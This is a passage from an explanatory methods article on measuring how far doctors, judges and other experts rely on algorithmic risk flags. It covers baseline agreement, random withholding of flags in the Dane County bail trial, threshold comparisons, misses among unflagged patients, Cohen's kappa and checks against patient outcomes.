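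Participants' final answers agreed with the AI 73% of the time. In the two-step groups, participants who first disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 35% of the time. If they rarely abandoned an answer that already matched, the formula gives a baseline agreement of about 59%. Participants were right 67% of the time before seeing the AI's answer, and the AI was right 73% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%, so they would agree in 58%, which is close to the baseline estimate. Much of the agreement can therefore be explained by both usually being right.

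The two-step groups took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes against 13.8 for the whole study. They also agreed with the AI slightly more often, although chance could explain that difference (p = .06), and they accepted its wrong answers significantly more often. This is surprising, because designers have proposed the two-step workflow to make people think for themselves. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to advice. They also cite an earlier experiment with veterinary radiologists in which the two-step workflow made agreement less likely. These conflicting results make it hard to predict whether a two-step workflow would raise or lower a hospital's agreement rate.

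A hospital can avoid this by asking doctors for their own judgement before they see the flag, but only for a random sample of flagged patients. It would estimate *b* from those answers and *A* from the flags that doctors answered in the usual way. It could no longer see individual doctors change their answers, but the result would describe the workflow it actually uses. The remaining weakness is that a doctor who has to write down a judgement may think harder than one who doesn't.

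### Switching and reported trust

The switch rate leaves out cases where the expert and the model already agreed, but the evidence is mixed on whether this makes it a better measure of trust than the agreement rate. In the student experiment, both rates had a weak correlation of 0.25 with participants' answers to a trust questionnaire. Srinivasan and Thomason asked participants to rate their trust in the AI after every case and found correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95 between that rating and the switch rate in the next case.

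Most of this gap probably comes from the method. Spillner and colleagues compared individual participants, who differ in many ways besides trust. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled everyone's decisions, grouped them by the preceding trust rating and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between people. Their participants also learned after each case whether the AI had been right, which gave them a better basis for trusting and following it. The two results are compatible. People tend to switch more when they trust the system more, but one person's switch rate is a poor guide to their trust in it.

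### Silent mode and control groups

A hospital can also estimate baseline agreement by running the model in silent mode, which stores the flags without showing them to doctors. The hospital then compares the flags with what doctors thought or did at the time. Many hospitals could do this before launch, while they check the model's accuracy.

It is hard to find out what the doctors thought, because charts rarely state plainly whether a patient is at high risk. The hospital could ask doctors about every patient on a ward, using the same wording as the later flags so that a change of question doesn't distort the comparison.

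Alternatively, it could compare actions. The Indiana pilot had something close to a silent period, since its comparison group came from the month before the messages began. If planning a goals-of-care discussion or palliative care consultation counts as agreement, *b* is 10% (4 of 42 patients) and *A* is 21% (9 of 42). The message then led experts to agree in about 13% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, although with so few patients the true figure could easily be zero.

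Silent mode delays any benefit from the flags, and its estimate of baseline agreement comes from an earlier period than the agreement it is compared with. A new group of junior doctors, a bad flu season or a training course could change how often doctors call patients high-risk. Baseline agreement can also change as doctors gain experience with the flags, so an estimate from before launch may not hold a year later.

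Comparing groups of doctors over the same period avoids seasonal differences. In the matched BJC study, 60% of patients had a documented discussion with the message and 16% without it, so the message led to a discussion in about 52% of the cases that would otherwise not have had one. In the randomised trial of 70 hospital doctors, the shares were 34.7% and 19.6%, which puts the equivalent figure at about 19%. In both cases *s* measures the effect of the whole notification, not just the model's judgement.

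*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used control groups to estimate influence in experiments that had not recorded a first answer. It reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. Six datasets included each person's answers before and after the advice. In the other four, one group had answered with AI advice and another without it. For each case in these four, the potential for change was the share of the control group that disagreed with the AI, and the actual change was the difference in agreement with the AI between the two groups. Dividing the actual change by the potential for change gives (*A* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), which is the formula for *s* when *r* is zero.

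Across all ten datasets, people's own judgement differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. They switched to the AI's answer in 34% of disagreements where it was right and 20% where it was wrong, or about 29% overall. These figures imply that people ended up agreeing with the AI in roughly 76% of cases, and that the advice added only about 10 percentage points to that rate. The endoscopy and student-record results were similar, with agreement in the 70s or low 80s and people switching in about a third of disagreements or fewer.

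The control-group method has a weakness when few people judge each case. One of the four datasets came from Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, in which only five people in the control group labelled each review, so the estimated baseline for a review could only be a multiple of 20%. When the group with advice agreed with the AI less often than the control group, Berger and colleagues set the rate for that case to zero. This raises the average because it removes only the negative chance differences. They also used zero when the whole control group agreed with the AI, which lowers the average because switching can't be measured in such a case. A hospital could avoid both problems by calculating *A* and *b* across all its flags and applying the formula once.

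### Withholding flags at random

The most reliable way to estimate the effect of a flag is to withhold some flags at random. The cases with and without a visible flag should then be alike in everything else. The share of cases that experts call high-risk estimates *b* when the flag is withheld and *A* when it is shown.

A team that included the statistician Kosuke Imai and the legal scholar James Greiner did this in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judicial officer there (called a judge in most of the research) decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or to set cash bail. The county had adopted the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to score their risk of missing court or being arrested again. A second formula combines the scores with local policies to recommend one of the two options.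 The officer can ignore the recommendation.

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the assessment was available in about half of the hearings. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and that the resulting assignment was effectively random. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and defence lawyers sometimes described the person's job, family and ties to the area.

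*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the recommendations with the judge's decisions in 1,891 of these cases. The researchers could calculate the recommendation even when the judge didn't see it.

| Recommendation | Judge's agreement without seeing it | Judge's agreement after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
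| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Either | 659 of 943 (70%) | 716 of 948 (76%) |

The judge's decisions matched the assessment's recommendations in 76% of cases when the recommendations were available and 70% when they weren't. The assessment therefore raised agreement by about 6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2. A county that knew only the 76% figure could have concluded that its judges relied heavily on the assessment.

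A recommendation of cash bail is the closest equivalent to a high-risk flag, and the judge agreed with these recommendations much less often than with recommendations overall. The agreement rate was 52% (*A*), compared with 43% (*b*) expected without the assessment. If the assessment never turned agreement into disagreement, it changed the decision in about 15% of the cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed (95% interval about 1% to 26%). The overall agreement rate looks high because most recommendations were for a signature bond, which the judge usually chose anyway.

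*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the trial's final report, also describes a modest shift towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the assessment was available and 58% when it wasn't. An increase in cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. The changes in decisions did not lead to detectable changes in new arrests, missed court dates or days in jail.

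### What random withholding can miss

Random withholding shows only the net change in agreement. In Dane County, the assessment could have persuaded 15% of would-be disagreers and led no would-be agreers to disagree, or it could have persuaded more and led some would-be agreers to disagree. We can't tell from the trial which happened, because nobody recorded what the same judge would have decided about the same person in the other condition.

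Comparing shown flags with withheld ones also takes many cases when baseline agreement is high. If the first hospital showed half of 700 flags and withheld the other half, it would be trying to detect a 5-point difference in agreement (85% versus 80%) with a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way. It would need about 900 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The second hospital, where baseline agreement is 40%, would need only a few dozen patients to detect the effect.

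A trial can also underestimate the flags' effect if the same expert sees flags for some cases but not others. A doctor who learns from the flags that a certain blood test predicts death may start checking it for every patient, which would move their judgements closer to the model's even when the flag is withheld. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges with different biases and examined how those biases would alter the estimated effect on decisions. Assigning whole groups of doctors either to see flags or not to see them makes this spillover less likely, but it leaves fewer independent units to compare, as with the repeated answers of 20 doctors.

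The result also depends on what the expert can see without the flag. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a similar trial that Greiner's group ran in four Utah counties, where judges made their first decision from paper files, without a hearing. They had the charges, the police affidavit and any criminal history they chose to look up online. A judge who sees the risk score might skip that search, and the score would then replace some of the judge's own evidence as well as adding to it. A baseline from Utah would not necessarily apply in Dane County, where defence lawyers could speak up. The assessment there also went to the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, so part of its effect may have come through their arguments.

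When a flag is withheld in a hospital, the doctor may assume that the model gave the patient a low score, whereas the judge in Dane County could tell that the assessment was missing. The doctor might then be less likely to call the patient high-risk than if the model didn't exist, which would make *b* too low and the flag's apparent influence too high.

### Comparing patients around the threshold

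If a hospital can't withhold flags, it can use its threshold as a natural experiment. A patient with a score of 0.26 is probably much like one with a score of 0.24, but at BJC's threshold of 0.25 only the first can trigger a message. Ben-Michael and colleagues mention earlier studies of algorithms that used thresholds this way, and others that compared places that introduced an algorithm at different times.

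Suppose doctors record a risk judgement for every patient. They call 45% of the patients just below the threshold high-risk, and 70% of those just above it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, *b* is 45%, *A* is 70%, and the flag changed doctors' judgements in 25 of every 55 cases where they would have disagreed with it, or about 45%. In practice, the hospital would fit a trend on each side of the threshold, because patients with higher scores are slightly sicker even within a narrow range.

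Patients lose nothing under this method, since everyone above the threshold still gets a flag. Its main weakness is that the estimate applies only near the threshold. Baseline agreement is probably much higher for patients with scores of 0.8, whom any doctor would recognise as very ill, so the hospital can't apply the 45% to all its flags. The method also requires doctors' judgements about unflagged patients, and enough patients with scores close to the threshold.

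The comparison fails if something besides the flag changes at the same score. The BJC team's chart review removed some patients above the threshold, so comparing only the remaining ones with everyone just below it would mix the effect of the message with the effect of that selection. Similarly, a hospital that also sends a palliative care nurse to every patient above the threshold couldn't separate the nurse's effect from the flag's. As with withheld flags, doctors may also take the lack of a flag just below the threshold as a sign of low risk.

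### When withholding a flag is acceptable

Withholding flags is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether they do any good, which medical researchers call equipoise. This is often the case with a new mortality model. A flag might lead to a conversation the patient wanted, or it might upset a family for no reason and take the doctor away from someone else. If the hospital withholds a patient's flag, the patient still receives the usual care from doctors who can read the same record the model used.

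The case for randomising is stronger if the hospital can't act on every flag. On days when more patients were eligible than the BJC team's limit of four, the team could have chosen four by lottery. It would have sent the same number of messages and had a randomised comparison group. But some of the sickest patients would have lost the priority that their scores gave them. The team could have reduced this risk by always sending messages about patients above some higher score and drawing lots among the others.

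Withholding a flag is much harder to justify once good evidence shows that it helps, or when a short delay could kill someone. With sepsis, for example, treatment can't wait for a trial to finish. A hospital could instead run the model silently before launch, or compare two versions of the alert. Asking for the doctor's judgement first may also be acceptable if it delays the alert by only a few seconds, but not if an unanswered question can hold the alert back for an hour.

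A hospital that withholds flags should set the length of the trial in advance and have an ethics committee approve the trial. Someone outside the treating team should monitor the results and be able to stop the trial early. Doctors should also know that some flags will be missing, so that they don't assume a patient without a flag is at low risk. Telling them may make them more alert than usual, which would raise the baseline, but this is a minor drawback compared with the danger of that mistake.

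In court, it is less clear who loses when a flag is missing. In 284 cases, the Dane County judge decided without the assessment and differed from its recommendation. The recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision in 195 of them. Showing the assessment could therefore lead to a defendant paying money or spending time in jail, while withholding it could leave the public exposed to a risk the judge had overlooked. The county stopped withholding assessments after two and a half years. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a county official announced that the court would print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020.

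## Examining the cases the model did not flag

Doctors' answers to flags contain no information about the 200 patients in the invented hospital who died without a flag.

Suppose two wards, North and South, each have the same numbers of patients, deaths and flags as the invented hospital. Staff on each ward accept 850 of the 1,000 flags, including 290 of the 300 correct ones. The wards differ in how many of the 200 patients the model missed are recognised as high-risk by staff on their own.

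| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 85% | 85% |
| Dying patients found, flagged | 290 of 300 | 290 of 300 |
| Dying patients found, not flagged | 150 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Dying patients found, total | 440 of 500 | 330 of 500 |

South's staff overlook 170 dying patients and North's overlook 60, but their agreement rates are the same. South's staff may be treating the absence of a flag as a sign that a patient is safe. They may also just be busier or less experienced, and would have overlooked the same patients without the model.

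### Compliance and reliance on silence

Alarm researchers have long distinguished acting on a warning (compliance) from relying on the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong (usually called "reliance"). Meyer (2001) proposed the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, after an experiment in which students ran a simulated production process with the help of a warning indicator.

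In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance with alerts, and misses should reduce reliance on silence. Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested this on 56 people, some of them licensed pilots, who flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and watching for system failures. False alarms were associated with poorer handling of the failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were relatively independent.

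A follow-up experiment in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) cast doubt on that. In it, 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge went out of range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had a perfect voice alert. A second had an alert that caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms, and a third had an alert that gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The fourth group had no alert. The agreement figures below combine the published rates for correct and incorrect alerts and silences.

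| Alert system | Agreement with alerts | Agreement with silence | Response time to true alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | 93% | 0.41 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 67% | 92% | 1.69 seconds |
| Many misses | 100% | 48% | 0.37 seconds |

Misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose system missed most failures still accepted every alert quickly. But they also kept checking the gauge and found 95% of the failures the system had missed, though their tracking got somewhat worse. Their responses to alerts alone would have shown 100% agreement and no sign of the extra checking.

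False alarms reduced compliance, as expected, but they also seemed to reduce reliance on the system's silence. This system never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. Yet even before any alert, they tracked the target worse than students with perfect alerts or no alerts, which suggests that they were watching the gauge. An earlier eye-tracking experiment by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had suggested the same thing.

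Later studies disagree about this spillover. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016) found none in either direction among 88 participants. It also found that trust helped explain why false alarms reduced compliance, but not why misses reduced reliance on silence. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer let 72 students accept a small penalty to look at an image again before deciding. When the researchers described the task as cancer screening, a system prone to false alarms led students to re-check both its alerts and its silences often. Re-checking fell sharply when they described the task as sorting two types of tissue. The spillover may therefore depend on how dangerous a miss seems.

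Trust may also depend on which errors people notice. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more damage because they are more obvious than misses. In support of this, *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites a study in which misses and false alarms that were equally easy to spot had similar effects on trust. In a hospital, a doctor can often see within days that a flag was wrong, whereas a patient the model missed may die after leaving the ward. Doctors could then keep relying on the model when it doesn't flag a patient, long after its misses should have made them cautious.

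### What clinicians overlook when the system is silent

Several medical experiments suggest that when a system fails to flag a problem, people can be less likely to find it than they would be without the system. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 medical students prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients, each with one serious error in the list of requested drugs. Without an alert system, the students missed 49% of the errors. They missed 8% when the system warned them correctly and 78% when it failed to warn them, even though they had been told always to check the drug reference. In the scenarios where the system missed the error, it also gave a false warning about a safe drug. This may have distracted the students, so the missing alert may not account for the whole increase.

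Radiologists showed a similar effect in a small pilot. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with simulated AI results. The AI result was "normal" for four X-rays that showed cancer. Radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan for about 3% of these when they had no AI result, and for 21% to 33% when they had one, depending on how it was presented. Each percentage is based on only 20 readings. An explicit "normal" is also a stronger signal than the absence of a flag.

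*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* tested AI support on a larger set of mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI, radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it, so they found 23 fewer overall. They also sent fewer healthy women for further tests, so the AI may have made them less willing to recall women in general, rather than making them overlook unflagged cancers in particular.

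A study of rejected flags alone would miss many of clinicians' errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, AI was the first reader of each mammogram and a radiologist was the second. The radiologists missed 45 cancers. They had rejected a correct AI flag in 13 of these cases, and the AI had also missed the cancer in the other 32.

Clinicians may miss fewer cases if they examine each one before seeing the model's flags. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested untrained students on mammograms and found that they missed fewer cancers overall when they searched each image before seeing the computer's marks. But Kunar also cites eye-tracking evidence that people search less of an image when they know that computer marks will follow.

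### Correcting errors but taking less initiative

Experts can check a system's suggestions carefully and still overlook what it leaves out. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied 18 people with clinical training, 14 of them still in medical school. The participants had to mark every medical concept in a set of patient notes and link each one to the right entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000. The abbreviation "MS", for instance, could mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or mental status.

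In the first stage, participants chose a piece of text themselves, and some then saw ten suggested labels. They searched for alternatives 17% of the time when the list included a correct label and 82% to 85% of the time when the model had failed to find one, so they usually noticed that the suggestions were inadequate. They were easier to mislead when the researchers removed a correct label that the model would normally have found. In those cases they searched 73% of the time, and they correctly labelled 53% of the concepts, compared with 76% in the other groups.

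In the second stage, most participants received notes in which the system had already marked and labelled about three-quarters of the concepts. They could accept, change or delete each suggestion. They accepted more than 99% of the fully correct ones, while the median participant accepted only 17% of the wrong labels unchanged. If 85% of the labels were right, as in the standard version, the agreement rate would be roughly 87%, and participants would appear from a log of those answers to be paying attention.

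Participants who received suggestions added fewer concepts of their own. The median participant with suggestions found 58% of the concepts that the system had not marked, compared with 74% for those without. Only three people worked without suggestions, so that comparison is weak by itself. Comparing each person with their own first-stage results is more convincing. Results dropped by an average of 12% for participants with suggestions and improved by 4% for those without. Only one person with suggestions did better than before.

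The participants did not notice the change. Everyone who had received suggestions said these made the remaining text easier to mark. One person reported double-checking for anything missing, but the share of unmarked concepts that person found fell from 63% to 37%. The drop was also unrelated to how well people had done in the first stage, so a hospital couldn't prevent it just by choosing its most accurate staff.

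People still labelled slightly more concepts correctly overall with the suggestions, because the suggestions covered so many of the common ones. Levy and colleagues were more worried about using the results to train the next model, since the unmarked concepts were the ones it most needed to learn. The notes also did not affect any patient's care, and clinicians might search more thoroughly when a miss could hurt someone.

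### The full table and Cohen's kappa

To compare the experts with the model on all patients, a hospital also has to ask the experts about unflagged patients. Suppose experts in the invented hospital call 450 of the 9,000 unflagged patients high-risk.

| | Experts: high-risk | Experts: not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,300 | 8,700 | 10,000 |

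The bottom row makes it possible to see that the model flagged only 65% of the 1,300 patients whom experts consider high-risk. The agreement rate can't show this. Experts and the model agree on 850 + 8,550 = 9,400 patients, so raw agreement is 94%.

That figure sounds better than it is, because most patients are at low risk and the two would often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

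κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the model flagged 10% of patients and experts called 13% high-risk, but the two sets of ratings were unrelated, both would rate 0.10 × 0.13 = 1.3% of patients high-risk and 0.90 × 0.87 = 78.3% not high-risk. Chance agreement is therefore 79.6%, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.796)/(1 − 0.796), or about 0.71, which means that the observed agreement was 71% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

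Kappa depends heavily on how common high risk is. Throughout the next table, experts accept 85% of flags and call 5% of unflagged patients high-risk. Only the share of patients the model flags changes.

| Patients flagged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 94% | 0.71 |
| 1% | 95% | 0.24 |

When the model flags only 1% of patients, experts call almost six unflagged patients high-risk for every flag they accept. Kappa falls sharply even though raw agreement rises slightly. A hospital shouldn't compare its kappa with that of an intensive care unit where half the patients are at high risk, and it should publish the full agreement table alongside kappa.

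Flagged cases alone can't produce a useful kappa. The model rates all of them "high-risk", so if experts accept 85%, the agreement expected by chance is also 85%. Kappa's numerator is observed agreement minus chance agreement, so kappa is zero at any agreement rate below 100% and undefined at 100%. With the unflagged patients included, the same 85% acceptance rate could give a kappa of 0.91 if experts called none of those patients high-risk, or 0.23 if they called 3,000 of them high-risk.

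A high kappa also does not mean that staff find more of the patients who die. If staff on North and South each call 450 unflagged patients high-risk, both wards have a kappa of 0.71, although North's 450 include 150 of the patients the model missed and South's include only 40. If South's staff instead call 120 unflagged patients high-risk, including the same 40, their kappa rises to 0.85. It is then higher than North's partly because South's staff share more of the model's mistakes.

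### Sampling unflagged cases for review

Reviewing all 9,000 unflagged patients would take too long, but a random sample can estimate how many high-risk patients the model missed and how many of those the staff had noticed. A hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Draw patients at random from everyone the model scored but did not flag, and mix in some flagged patients so that reviewers can't assume that every chart is unflagged.
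2. Remove the score, the flag, the outcome and any notes written after the model made its prediction. Reviewers who know that a patient died will find warning signs more easily.
3. Have two clinicians who did not treat the patient judge the risk separately, using the same question that doctors answer for flags. A third can settle disagreements.
4. For each unflagged patient whom the reviewers call high-risk, check whether the treating team had already recorded the risk or taken the recommended action.

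If the review happens while patients are still in the hospital, reviewers should warn the treating team about anyone who seems in danger. For a mortality model, the hospital can later use death records to find the unflagged patients who died, and review their charts along with some from survivors. Random sampling matters most when a missed case may leave no trace in the records, as with undetected child neglect.

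The sample size depends on the miss rate among unflagged patients, also called the false omission rate. In the invented hospital this is 200 of 9,000, or 2.2%. The model missed 40% of deaths, but reviewers sampling unflagged charts will find missed patients at the 2.2% rate. If *p* is the miss rate, a sample of about 3/*p* patients has a 95% chance of including at least one missed case. Estimating the rate to within plus or minus half its value takes about five times as many patients.

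| Miss rate | To find at least one | To estimate within half the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 290 |
| 2.2% | 130 | 680 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 3,060 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15,350 |

These sizes assume that the sample is a small fraction of the unflagged patients. In the invented hospital it would be a larger fraction, so a sample of about 630 would be enough instead of 680. To show that North's staff catch more of the cases the model missed than South's staff do (75% against 20%), the hospital would need about 15 missed cases from each ward, and so would have to review about 675 charts per ward.

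Checking a sample of unflagged cases and finding no misses is also useful, because it limits how high the miss rate could be. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* evaluated 3,902 head scans for bleeding. Two radiologists and all three algorithms called 3,517 of them negative, and experts re-examined only the other 385, confirming 176 bleeds. If 1% of the unanimous negatives contained a bleed, there would be about 35 more. Re-reading a random 300 of those negatives and finding no bleeds would have shown with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than about 1%.

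Reviewers can find more missed cases by sampling more heavily from patients just below the threshold. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged patients have scores near it and account for 100 of the 200 missed deaths. A simple random sample of 600 unflagged patients would include about 13 missed deaths, whereas a sample of 300 from near the threshold and 300 from the rest would include about 34. The hospital must weight each group by its share of the unflagged patients, or the estimated miss rate would be 5.6% instead of 2.2%. In this example the weighted estimate is no more precise than the one from the simple sample, but reviewers have many more missed cases to learn from.

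The hospital should also be careful about which misses it counts. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examined 85,220 mammograms that an AI system would have ruled out. Of these, 223 were from women with breast cancer, a gross miss rate of 0.26%. The net miss rate counts only the 141 cancers that radiologists had caught, which would be missed if nobody read those mammograms, and was 0.17%. On the hospital's two wards, the net rate is 1.7% on North and 0.4% on South, but the same model looks safer on South only because staff there catch fewer of its misses.

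Routine checks of unflagged cases also make an organisation less dependent on its model. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the main US food assistance programme. When reviewers checked only the cases AI had flagged, between 17 and 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors, depending on how reliably the AI detected errors. When reviewers also did ordinary checks on unflagged cases, between 25 and 27 met it. Flagged cases received no ordinary check afterwards, so the combined approach suffered more when a reviewer failed to correct an error the AI had found.

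## Checking accepted and rejected flags against outcomes

Once a hospital knows which flagged patients died within 30 days, it can check whether doctors accepted the right flags. A flag counts as right if the patient died in that time and wrong otherwise. Suppose two hospitals each raise 1,000 flags, and doctors at each accept 850. One hospital uses Model A, the model from the invented hospital, and 300 of its flagged patients die within 30 days. The other uses Model B, and 800 of its flagged patients die in the same period.

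| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags accepted | 290 of 300 | 720 of 800 |
| Wrong flags accepted | 560 of 700 | 130 of 200 |
| Agreement rate | 85% | 85% |
| Accepted flags that were right | 34% | 85% |
| Rejected flags that were right | 7% | 53% |

The doctors using Model A made 570 errors (560 wrong acceptances and 10 wrong rejections), compared with the 700 they would have made by accepting every flag. The doctors using Model B made 210 errors, slightly more than the 200 they would have made by accepting every flag, because more than half of the flags they rejected were right. If overlooking a dying patient counts as four times as bad as holding an unnecessary discussion, the Model B doctors' weighted total rises to 450, while the total for accepting every flag stays at 200.

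A hospital that knows only its agreement rate and its model's precision can still calculate a range for the share of accepted flags that are right. With Model A, at most 300 of the 850 accepted flags can be right, or 35%. At least 150 must be right, or 18%, because doctors rejected only 150 flags in total. The same reasoning gives a range of 76% to 94% for Model B. But the hospital can't tell from these totals how many rejected flags were right, since all or none of them could be under either model. To find out, it has to match each answer to the patient's outcome.

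### What the BJC doctors' answers added

Saleska and colleagues did this for BJC in a preprint from June 2026. The hospitalists disagreed with 15.7% of the answered alerts. They disagreed more often when patients were younger or less severely ill, and for some diagnoses, including COVID-19. The model's score presumably already reflects age and severity, so some doctors may have discounted the risk for these factors twice. The disagreement over COVID-19 may have a different explanation, because treatment changed quickly during the programme's first years and doctors could have noticed before the changes appeared in the model's data.

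The researchers then compared two ways of narrowing the flagged group. One kept only patients with a risk score of at least 50%, instead of the usual 25%. The other kept only patients whose doctors agreed with the alert. Both were only slightly better than chance at separating patients who died within 30 days from those who survived, with an AUC of about 0.55 to 0.57.

For a yes-or-no answer, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A value of 0.55 to 0.57 means that doctors accepted flags for dying patients 10 to 14 percentage points more often than flags for survivors. This difference may still be useful. If 30% of flagged patients died and the gap was 12 points, about 33% of patients whose flags doctors accepted would have died, compared with 14% of those whose flags they rejected. Rejecting a flag would then lower the estimated risk by more than half, although accepting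 one would barely raise it.

Doctors' agreement had higher sensitivity than the 50% threshold, but lower specificity and overall accuracy. Saleska and colleagues suggest that agreement may be preferable because it identified more of the patients who later died. But its sensitivity was higher largely because the doctors kept more patients. Someone who accepted 84% of the alerts at random would also find about 84% of the deaths. A fairer test would compare the doctors' choices with a score threshold that kept the same number of patients.

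Agreement had a much clearer link with later care. When doctors agreed, patients were substantially more likely to have a documented goals-of-care discussion, a palliative care referral or a change in their resuscitation status. The researchers weighted the data to make patients with accepted and rejected alerts more alike, and concluded that agreement was critical for prompting action. That conclusion is stronger than the data support, because a doctor who had already decided to call palliative care would probably also click "agree", and weighting can't adjust for an unrecorded plan.

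### Why the AUC is lower among flagged patients

Most hospital patients who survive are obviously in little danger, so they are easy to rank below those who die. Considering only flagged patients removes nearly all of these easy comparisons. The survivors who remain have high scores, and many look as ill as the patients who die.

This effect can be large, as it is on North, one of the two wards described earlier. The staff there accepted the same mix of right and wrong flags as Model A's doctors, which gives an AUC of 0.58 among flagged patients. Across the whole ward, they identified 440 of the 500 patients who died. If they called 450 unflagged patients high-risk, they wrongly labelled 860 of the 9,500 survivors, and their AUC for the ward is 0.89. A study limited to flagged patients would therefore make these doctors look much less skilled than a study of the whole ward would.

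BJC's figures come from an even narrower group, because staff screened the alerts before sending them and the analysis covers only answered alerts. A very high agreement rate also limits the AUC, since doctors who accept nearly every flag can't separate many patients by risk. In *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions*, hospitalists said that all 42 patients were at risk, so their yes-or-no answers had an AUC of 0.5.

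But selection may not be the whole explanation. *Improving End-of-Life Screening in the Emergency Department With Collaborative Artificial Intelligence* (Haimovich, Erion-Barner and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,479 emergency patients aged 65 or over, whether or not a model rated them high-risk. Doctors' answers to the surprise question about death within six months had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 51%, which gives an AUC of about 0.67. A model using the patients' records had an AUC of 0.79, and adding the doctors' answers raised it only to 0.80.

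The combined model's predicted risks did match the observed death rates more closely. Fitting a new model to the hospital's own patients could have produced some of that improvement even without the doctors' answers. The doctors also answered for only 38% of eligible patients. Still, the study makes it less likely that the selection of patients hid a great deal of knowledge that BJC's hospitalists had about 30-day mortality.

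### When disagreement predicts survival

*Supporting Acute Advance Care Planning with Precise, Timely Mortality Risk Predictions* (Wang, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports that patients at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York, usually had better outcomes when the doctor disagreed with a model's alert. The model estimated the risk of death or hospice care within 60 days, using data available before the patient arrived. The alert asked the attending physician whether they agreed and prompted them to discuss the patient's wishes for future care.

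Physicians agreed with the alert in 81.8% of 340 admissions in 2019, and 72.3% of the patients received advance care planning. Wang and colleagues report lower figures, with agreement of about 71% and at least one planning note in 65% of admissions. Unanswered alerts could explain the difference in agreement. If the higher figure excluded them and the lower one counted them as disagreements, the two would match at a response rate of 87%.

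But unanswered alerts can't explain why the planning figure is lower as well, because a note is in the chart whether or not the doctor answered the alert. The figures more likely cover different periods or groups of patients, and the hospital may also have changed how it counted. The 71% may even be a share of physicians rather than alerts, as the published summary describes it. Until the denominators are clear, the two figures don't show that agreement fell.

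*Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model* (Major and Aphinyanaphongs, 2020) reports that clinicians wanted at least three in four of the model's flags to be correct. In testing, the threshold that achieved this caught only 4.6% of deaths, although the model's AUC was 0.87. Over nine months of live use, the model flagged 104 of 41,728 admissions. Of the 77 flags that came at a suitable time, 50 (65%) were correct. With so few flags, the true precision could be anywhere from about 54% to 75%.

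If that 65% also applied to the 340 admissions in 2019, doctors who agreed with 81.8% of flags must have accepted wrong flags in at least 17% of all cases. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding, because doctors can accept many wrong flags and still mostly reject the ones for patients who will do well.

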